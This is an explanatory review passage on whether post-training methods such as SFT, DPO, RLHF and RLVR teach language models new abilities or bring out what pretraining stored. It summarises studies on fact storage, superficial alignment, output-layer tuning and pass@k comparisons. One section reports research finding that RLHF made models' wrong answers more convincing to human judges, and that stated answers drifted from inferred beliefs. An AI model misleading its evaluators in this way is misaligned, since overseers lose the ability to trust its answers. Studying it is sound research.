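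For example, suppose the DPO model solves each of two problems on 3% of attempts, so its average pass@16 is 39% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If RLVR makes the model solve the first problem every time but cuts its success on the second to 0.1%, pass@16 rises to 51% and pass@256 falls to 61%. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search more widely. The reversal is consistent with that, but they didn't change the effective rank independently of the training. The loss of variety could have lowered the effective rank, or the two could simply have occurred together.

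### Why effective rank doesn't measure knowledge

Effective rank is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it doesn't consistently rise as the model learns. Across the checkpoints of six Pythia and OLMo-2 models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, from −0.62 to −0.89. The relationship also isn't stable, since accuracy improved while effective rank rose and kept improving while it fell.

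Another problem is that effective rank weights each direction by its variance, and the directions with the most variance may contribute little to the answers. Li and colleagues removed those directions from the hidden states, or kept only those, and measured SciQ accuracy again. Accuracy is in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Intact | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 50 |
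|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8 | 84.9 | 22.5 | 83.5 | 31.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6 | 89.3 | 20.2 | 90.6 | 32.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0 | 96.6 | 15.5 | 97.0 | 30.8 |

On SciQ, OLMo-2-7B lost almost no accuracy when the ten directions with the most variance were removed from its hidden state, and it did worse than guessing when only those ten were kept. Removing the top 50 didn't lower accuracy either, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model needs the full range of directions. Keeping only ten of 4,096 directions also discards nearly the whole hidden state, and ten random directions would probably have failed too. The test does show that the information needed for SciQ is available outside the directions that vary most. A direction with 0.1% of the variance could encode the answer to every question, and adding it would change the effective rank by less than 1%.

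### Facts that fine-tuning can't reach

A model can also memorise a fact during pretraining in a form that later fine-tuning cannot bring out. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, so that no question or answer could have leaked in from the web. Each biography contained six facts: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and place of work. In one example, Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked at Meta.

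They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The training data included these people's biographies but no questions about them, so the models had to apply the question format to facts from pretraining.

A follow-up under the same main title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found that with one biography per person, the fine-tuned model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers could be guesses, since many of the employers are in New York. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was above 96.6%. A larger model, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not fix the low accuracy with single biographies, even though the model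 could predict the text of the biographies.

Varying the order of facts changes what the model can use to predict each one. If Anya's biography always has the same order, "Communications" always follows her name, birthday, birthplace and university, and the model can learn to predict it from that whole sequence. A question supplies only her name, so most of the sequence is missing. When her biographies give the facts in different orders, her name is the only cue that is always there. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with probes. A nearly linear probe could read a person's facts from the hidden states at the name after pretraining on varied biographies, but mostly could not after pretraining on a single biography per person, because the facts depended on the other words in the biography.

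A model can therefore store a fact in its weights, as the single-biography model did, without its hidden states containing that fact in a readable form when someone asks about it. Measuring hidden-state accuracy on the biography text itself would have greatly overestimated what fine-tuning could achieve.

This is some of the best support for the idea that pretraining limits what post-training can express. It comes close to the test described earlier, in which an experimenter uses the base model's hidden states to predict output accuracy after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked when a probe could read the facts from the hidden states at the person's name and failed when it couldn't. The limit applies to fine-tuning on other people's facts, though, and the experiment doesn't suggest that further training on reworded biographies would fail.

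Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for later, and those results fit less well with a clean division between learning facts and learning to express them. Accuracy on people without training questions was 86.6% with a single biography per person, and 77.7% with more natural biographies written by a Llama model. Training on questions had changed how the model stored facts about people those questions didn't cover. Questions made up four-fifths of the entries in this mixture, far more than in any web corpus, but the recipe for Olmo 3 also adds question-and-answer text before post-training, on a smaller scale.

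A model can sometimes learn to recall a fact that it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several wordings of the biographies for only some of the people, whom they call celebrities, accuracy also rose substantially for everyone else. The model apparently learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names in general. A model trained on the web, where famous people appear in many different texts, therefore probably does better on obscure facts than one would expect from the 9.7%.

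There is less evidence from models trained on natural text. Allen-Zhu and Li report that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed the main result on a pretrained Llama 7B model. The biography experiments also did not test written reasoning, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that it recovered many facts that real models could not recall directly. Allen-Zhu and Li controlled how often each fact was rephrased, which nobody can do as precisely with a natural corpus. Researchers could instead count the distinct wordings of many facts in an open corpus such as OLMo's, compare facts that appear equally often, and check whether those with more wordings are easier to recall after the same fine-tuning.

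## What supervised fine-tuning adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can improve a model's answers by teaching it something new or by bringing out something the base model could already do, which researchers call elicitation. The Baichuan account treats SFT as elicitation.

The difference is fairly easy to see with single facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to a base version of Google's PaLM 2 with ten different prompts, taking the greedy answer and 16 samples for each prompt. When they asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan. If SFT made it answer "Punta Gorda" every time, that would be elicitation. When they asked where Benedict is, the model never gave the expected answer, Hubbard County. If it gives that answer after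 being trained on it, SFT has probably taught it the fact. We can't be certain, because the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes identified correct answers that had not appeared in 1,000 samples.

Skills are harder to classify. A model that starts solving word problems after SFT may have learned to reason, or only to write out steps it could already perform. One way to find out is to look for the smallest change that brings out the skill. If that change is too small to contain the skill, the model must already have had it.

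### From a thousand examples to none

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a few examples should be enough to teach the style and format. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

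On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer the model's responses to those from a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. But the prompts were open-ended, such as requests for parenting advice, where tone and layout can matter as much as accuracy.

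In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues got a base model to follow instructions without fine-tuning. Their method, Urial, puts a carefully written explanation and a few examples in the prompt. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that they also found SFT mostly changes stylistic tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts much of this for chat models but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

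In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, code, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. Accuracy kept rising, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8, though this relationship must stop holding before accuracy reaches 100%.

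They also compared two copies of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The copy trained on 1,000 GSM8K examples got 46.5% right, and the copy trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples got 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same responses using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the other copy's 0.24% of the time. The kind of evaluation used in the LIMA study can therefore miss large differences in accuracy.

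GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. This is good evidence that a handful of examples is not enough, but weaker evidence that SFT taught the models to reason, because making an existing skill reliable could also take thousands of examples.

### Changing only the output layer

Yan and colleagues suggested that SFT improves expression by changing the output layer, but they did not measure how much accuracy a new output layer could add. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured this directly. They froze every other layer of a base model and trained its output layer to imitate a finished chat model. The modified model computes

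token scores = (W + ΔW) × h

where h is the base model's last hidden state, W is its original output matrix and ΔW is the change. At each token, training adjusted ΔW to reduce the KL divergence between the chat model's probabilities and those of the modified model. The frozen layers process any given text exactly as before, so Chen and colleagues call whatever ΔW can supply "superficial knowledge".

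The table shows Llama 2's scores on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and on two sets of prompts meant to draw out toxic or harmful text. Scores run from 0 to 1. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| Llama 2 model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxicity | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.037 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
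| 7B base, new output layer | 0.140 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B chat | 0.230 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B base | 0.066 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 13B base, new output layer | 0.226 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B chat | 0.324 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer matched the chat models on both safety measures. Across the two model sizes, it recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered less of the GSM8K gain in other models, about 25% in a Mistral model and 38% in a Qwen model.

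Neither safety score penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. Chen and colleagues also trained the new layer on questions from the same four datasets, so its large lead over LIMA-style training and Urial on several measures doesn't come from a fair comparison. Still, LIMA-style training raised the 7B model's rate of harmful responses from 0.66 to 0.84, which suggests that learning an assistant's format doesn't by itself make a model refuse harmful requests.

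The base and chat models' predictions differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a response. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it later in the response. In one problem, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. The one wrong digit would barely affect a count of changed tokens, even though it made the answer wrong.

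This example also shows how a new output layer can improve results even if the answer wasn't already in the hidden state at the end of the question. Different opening words lead to different hidden states later, so some of the gain on GSM8K probably came from getting the frozen layers to work through the problem in writing.

The experiment shows what a new output layer can do, but post-training may have produced the same change in behaviour by altering earlier layers instead. On GSM8K, an output layer trained to imitate the chat model still left about 40% of the gain missing, so changes in earlier layers probably matter for mathematics, although more training data might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also can't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF, because Llama 2's chat models went through both.

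### The shortest program that solves the task

Examples, prompts and output layers are hard to compare as measures of how small a change is. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all to bits. They define the *task complexity* of a task T at a score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

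The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short program with one.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper bound on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that supply a prompt, fine-tune the model on stored examples, or add stored weight changes. They counted the Python script and its data toward the program's length, but not the model or standard software libraries. They compressed text using the model's own probabilities to keep the data small, much as Voita and Titov compressed labels. Examples the model already predicts well therefore add very little to the program's length.

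Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The shortest script it could have contained takes 2,832 bits, leaving at most 1,526 bits, or about 190 bytes, for anything specific to the task. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining. The checkpoint also predates midtraining, which adds instructions and worked reasoning.

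Gaining another 6.2 points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long, and even longer programs hardly improved on that. This fits the steady gains Raghavendra and colleagues found, since a short program can bring out most of an ability while the rest takes much more data.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The figures below are the approximate program lengths at which each pretrained model reached its best score. IFEval tests whether responses follow rules such as "use only lowercase".

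| Task | Model | Program length before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SmolLM3 3B | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 7B | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) |
| IFEval | Olmo 3 7B | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) |

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The paper's conclusion describes this length as less than a kilobyte, although 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval.

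The drop from gigabytes is probably exaggerated. Fifty billion bits is about enough to store SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so that program seems to contain a complete fine-tuned model. But the researchers put the GSM8K training set at about 30 million bits. A program that stored the data and repeated the training exactly would produce the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter. The drop therefore likely starts from a few megabytes at most.

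The drop in program length also doesn't show whether post-training taught the ability or elicited it, because a model that learned a skill entirely in post-training would need only a short program afterwards too. The length needed before post-training is more useful for telling the two apart, and the 4,358-bit program is strong evidence for elicitation. Nor can the drop be credited to SFT alone, since both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, and Olmo 3 also had reinforcement learning.

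### Facts the base model lacks

Gekhman and colleagues tested what happens when SFT includes facts that the base model doesn't know. They sorted facts into four groups based on the model's answers to ten prompts for each fact. A fact was "HighlyKnown" if the greedy answer was always right, "MaybeKnown" if it was sometimes right, and "WeaklyKnown" if it was never right but a sampled answer sometimes was. If the right answer never appeared, the fact was "Unknown". They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on facts outside the training set.

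The model learned unknown facts much more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate development questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its other answers had become worse. With a training set that was half unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%. A linear regression over all the runs gave

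test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

where each bracket is a share of the whole training set. Learning the unknown half should therefore cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the observed fall. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

These models nearly always gave an answer, so lower accuracy meant more false answers. Removing the unknown examples or changing their answers to "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. With the changed answers, the model answered 58.7% of test questions at the peak and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes, it was just as accurate on the questions it answered.

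SFT on known facts also did more than teach a format, though its effect was still elicitation. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts answered 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly, while one trained only on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9% correctly. Both training sets used the same short question-and-answer format, so training on half-known facts seems to have helped the model recall other half-known facts.

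Raghavendra and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about new facts, that SFT for reasoning helps a model learn them. They fine-tuned two models on 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. One was the base model, and the other had already had SFT on questions that require several steps. After training on the events, the second model scored higher on direct questions about them (81% against 65%) and on two-step questions (55% against 37%). But it had also scored higher before that training, by 32% to 8% on direct questions and 27% to 12% on two-step ones. Its direct score rose by 49 points, compared with 57 for the base model, and its two-step score by 28 points, compared with 25.

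The earlier SFT helped more clearly when the researchers put the event in the prompt. The SFT model's two-step score then rose by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model. SFT seems to have improved the model's ability to use a fact it was given more than its ability to store one.

### Why new facts damage old ones

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on unknown facts also made the model worse at kinds of questions that were absent from the training data. For example, training it on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it less accurate about who founded a company. The researchers suggest that training on unknown facts teaches the model a general habit of answering without any basis.

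In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose instead that new facts overwrite parts of the representations that old facts use. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and varied which layers could change. The figures are percentages.

| Layers trained | Unknown facts learned | Known facts, in training | Known facts, held out |
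|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, without unknown facts | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the right format but added almost no new facts, and accuracy on held-out facts stayed high. When the feed-forward layers could change, the model learned the new facts, but its accuracy on the held-out ones fell about 15 points from its peak. Adding a KL penalty for departing from an earlier snapshot of the model reduced that drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Learning facts through SFT therefore doesn't have to cause false answers.

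To test their explanation, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million new facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. Names that mixed the two fell in between. The more closely a group's hidden states resembled those of real cities before training, the more that group lowered accuracy on real places.

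This is evidence against a simple habit of guessing, because the model had to learn answers about unfamiliar places in every case. It doesn't fully rule one out, because the model could learn to guess when it sees something like a code, and that habit would spread less readily to Milan than one learned from Bergadena.

Their mathematical account also fits only loosely. It predicts that damage grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with old ones. Measured by the cosine between hidden states, the overlap averages 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for realistic names. The product is then about 200,000 for a million codes and about 5,000 for ten thousand realistic names. The codes should therefore do more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Raw cosines may overstate the overlap, because hidden states often share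 a large common component. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and meant to predict the order of the effects, not their size.

Kaplan and colleagues raise the possibility that SFT damages a model's recall of old facts without erasing them. Probing for the held-out facts before and after SFT would test this. If the probe stayed accurate while the answers got worse, SFT would have widened the expression gap.

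### Telling teaching from elicitation

The best argument for elicitation is that some abilities take very little to bring out, as with the 190 bytes for Olmo 3 32B. But most of this evidence comes from small changes, and developers now use far more data. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on more than 2,000 times as many SFT examples as LIMA, so fine-tuning could have taught it much more.

The clearest evidence that SFT can teach a model something new comes from facts, since Kaplan and colleagues' model learned about 95% of the 8,000 facts it had not known. The argument that SFT also teaches skills depends mainly on two findings, that performance improves steadily with more data and that a new output layer alone could not produce all of the GSM8K gain. Both would also occur if SFT made earlier layers better at using a skill the model already had.

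Restricting which layers can change may help separate the explanations. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Ordinary SFT raised its score on a test of response quality from 38.8% to 50.5%, and training only the attention layers raised it to 47.2%. About 72% of the improvement therefore came without changing the feed-forward layers, which the model had needed for learning new facts. This doesn't prove that the 72% was elicitation, because attention layers might still learn new skills.

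A more direct test would vary the content of the fine-tuning data while keeping its format fixed. Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of geometry problems. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy on worked algebra solutions and another on the same number of worked geometry solutions, written in the same style. If the algebra copy reaches 45% and the geometry copy 60%, then 25 points of the geometry copy's 40-point gain didn't require any geometry in the fine-tuning data. The other 15 could come from teaching or elicitation.

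The experimenter could then look for a short prompt or a very small program that brings the base model close to 60%. If one exists, the geometry training mostly elicited abilities the model already had. Failing to find one would not prove that the training taught the model something new, because a better prompt might exist. The evidence for teaching would be much stronger if the gains came on problems that the base model never solved in many attempts with varied prompts, and if they disappeared when the experimenter removed a particular theorem from the training solutions.

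## What RLHF and reinforcement learning add

After SFT, developers usually train the model further using human preferences, RLVR, or both. PPO against a preference model hardly changed Baichuan's accuracy. It rewards responses that people like, so there is no direct reason to expect it to change accuracy. RLVR often raises accuracy a lot, but researchers disagree about whether it enables the model to do anything its base model could not.

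### What preference training changes inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues found vectors in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 medium, a small early model, that push its output towards toxic words. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic continuations. The model wrote less toxic text, but the vectors barely changed. Its hidden states had shifted away from the region that activates these vectors. When the researchers made the vectors easier to activate, the toxicity returned, which showed that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

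Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared DPO with SFT in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained copies to show more or less of two behaviours, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (going along with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, they used a classifier to pick out the feed-forward units that best predicted it, 26 for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. The researchers then used PCA to find the main directions in which those units' activations varied. The overlap between these directions before and after training is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if the two spaces are at right angles.

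| Behaviour | Trained to show | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | more | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 |
| Repetition | less | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 |
| Sycophancy | more | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 |
| Sycophancy | less | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.605 |

Overlap with the base model averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO, and the angles averaged 25.07 and 7.64 degrees. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structures behind a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly changes how the model uses them.

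However, DPO also seems to have changed the behaviour less. On the first of two sycophancy scores, the SFT copies trained towards opposite behaviours reached 0.886 and 0.442, while the DPO copies reached 0.370 and 0.342. This may be why the directions moved less under DPO. A fairer comparison would stop SFT once it had changed the behaviour as much as DPO did.

SFT also seems to have changed the structures less than "rewriting" suggests. The base model's directions still separated examples of each behaviour from other text 81% to 97% as well as the new directions did. Applying DPO after SFT moved the structures even further from the base model in all four cases, so DPO did not always leave them in place. The controlled runs included no RLHF with a reward model and no RLVR, so they are evidence about DPO rather than about reward optimisation in general.

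### Convincing answers and correct answers

Preference training can also make answers seem better than they are. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. An experimenter who judged the answers only by human approval would have concluded that RLHF had helped the model express what it knew.

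*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) compares what a model tells a user with what it seems to believe, as inferred from the probabilities it gives to the options in a multiple-choice question. After RLHF, the model's statements followed these inferred beliefs less closely. But the probabilities also come from the output layer, so the experiment shows that two kinds of output disagree. To show that RLHF widens the gap between hidden states and words, researchers would also need to probe the hidden states on the same questions before and after training.

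### The case that RLVR adds nothing new

RLVR makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve even in many attempts. They compared models before and after RLVR on six sets of mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They ran similar tests on code and on mathematics problems with images, starting from instruction-tuned models.

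The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained counterpart. In a separate run, RLVR raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

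Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the RLVR model can do. This limit depends on what the base model writes in many attempts, whereas the limit in the Baichuan study depends on what a probe can extract from the model's hidden states.

They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already among those the base model would produce. For two competition problems, they measured how well the base model predicted the RLVR model's responses. The perplexity was low, similar to that of the base model's more typical responses. But perplexity averages over tokens, so it can be low even when a solution depends on a very unlikely token. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering the probability of one crucial token from 100% to one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

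Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts shown. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation can teach new ways of reasoning. Because distillation is a form of SFT, the result is also evidence against the view that SFT only elicits abilities a model already has.

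### Why the crossing curves don't settle the question

Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would have a better chance.

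To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, and for five of six from AIME 2024, after they set aside one ambiguous case. These checks show that the base model often does more than guess, although six problems are very few. The code results are stronger evidence because code rarely passes by luck and the curves followed the same pattern.

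Whether RLVR appears to expand what a model can solve also depends on the number of attempts allowed per problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) drew 512 samples for each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base and from a copy trained with RLVR. The trained model was still 4.6 points ahead at 128 attempts, but at 256 the two were level, with 61.40% for the trained model and 61.64% for the base model, a difference of less than one problem. A researcher who stopped at 128 attempts would have reported that RLVR had expanded what the model could solve. Increasing the number of attempts indefinitely doesn't help either because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

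A base model can fail a problem in a few hundred attempts and still have the skills to solve it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost always fail. If RLVR raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the trained model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. On a pass@256 curve this would look like a new ability, even though the base model already got each step right fairly often.

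Models trained with ordinary RLVR also learn nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these problems most need new ways of reasoning. The results of Yue and colleagues may therefore reflect which problems the models could learn from, rather than a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

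### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues also tested which of the trained model's choices improve its answers. Their hybrid runs both models at every token. It uses the trained model's choice when the two models rank different tokens first, and otherwise samples from the base model. The results are percentages of the 120 AIME problems.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
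|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 61.64 |
| RLVR | 19.77 | 39.41 | 61.40 |
| Hybrid | 18.98 | 41.69 | 67.50 |

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but recovered more than 90% of the improvement on a single attempt. This is less surprising given that responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens per response. At the other positions, the two models agree on the most probable token, so the hybrid's most likely next token is always the trained model's first choice.

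At 256 attempts, the hybrid beat the RLVR model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Choosing one whole model at random for each response, in proportions that matched the hybrid's single-attempt accuracy, scored only 61.45%. What the trained model learned can therefore help solve more problems, even though its own samples don't show it. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain because the confidence interval includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say none of this proves that RLVR created solutions the base model could not reach.

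Simpler changes recovered less. In the main run, forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 13.23%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions lowered accuracy to 4.48%, although the trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response. In a sample of successful responses, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. So the benefit doesn't come from the reflective words alone, and it depends on where they appear.

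The researchers also tried *power sampling*, which favours responses that are already probable under the base model. It raised accuracy on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME. This is evidence against the idea that RLVR only makes the base model's most probable responses more probable. RLVR could still work by reweighting the base model's responses, because it favours correct ones, including those that are improbable under the base model. Power sampling also worked poorly on long answers, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

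### Longer training and new combinations of skills

The best-known result on the other side comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They report that the trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of pass@k tests, including on tasks the starting model never solved. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the comparison isn't with a base model. And as in the ten-step example, the starting model's repeated failure on a task doesn't show that it lacked the necessary steps.

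Synthetic tasks give better control because the experimenter knows which skills the model learned beforehand. Suppose f reverses a string and g removes its last letter, so that f(g("abcd")) is "cba". In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on individual string functions like these, but not on combinations of them. According to the summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning then helped the model combine functions in ways it had not seen and apply this ability in new settings. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

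The training problems have to require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

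*Composition-RL* (2026) reports results for larger models. The researchers linked ordinary problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. They trained some models on linked pairs and others on the original single problems, then tested both groups on chains of three.

| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27 | 69.39 |
| 8 billion | 46.42 | 73.73 |
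| 14 billion | 70.09 | 80.35 |
| 30 billion | 58.49 | 78.38 |

These are large gains on chains longer than any in the paired training. But the models trained on single problems could already solve many of the chains, so the experiment shows only that reinforcement learning improved an existing ability.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts helped when SFT had included two-part examples. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. This result conflicts with the string experiment. Possibly, a model with no practice at linking parts almost never finishes a three-part problem and so almost never earns a reward. Starting reinforcement learning with two-part problems would test this.

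A model can also learn things that a count of solved problems doesn't show. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They treated each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with more numbers than it had seen in training and build trees with new shapes. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes.

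There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if the training rewards combinations and the model sometimes succeeds at them. There is much less evidence that it can teach a skill the model lacks entirely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts the combinations as new abilities, because improving the parts a model can already solve produces solutions that the base model didn't have. Someone who defines an ability by its parts could accept the same results but call them elicitation of existing abilities.

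None of these comparisons measures hidden-state accuracy. To connect them to the Baichuan claim, an experimenter could probe the string model for the answer to f(g(x)) before reinforcement learning. If every probe failed, and the trained model later gave the answer without first writing out g(x), then the earlier hidden states would not have capped the trained model's accuracy.

### Small changes in the weights

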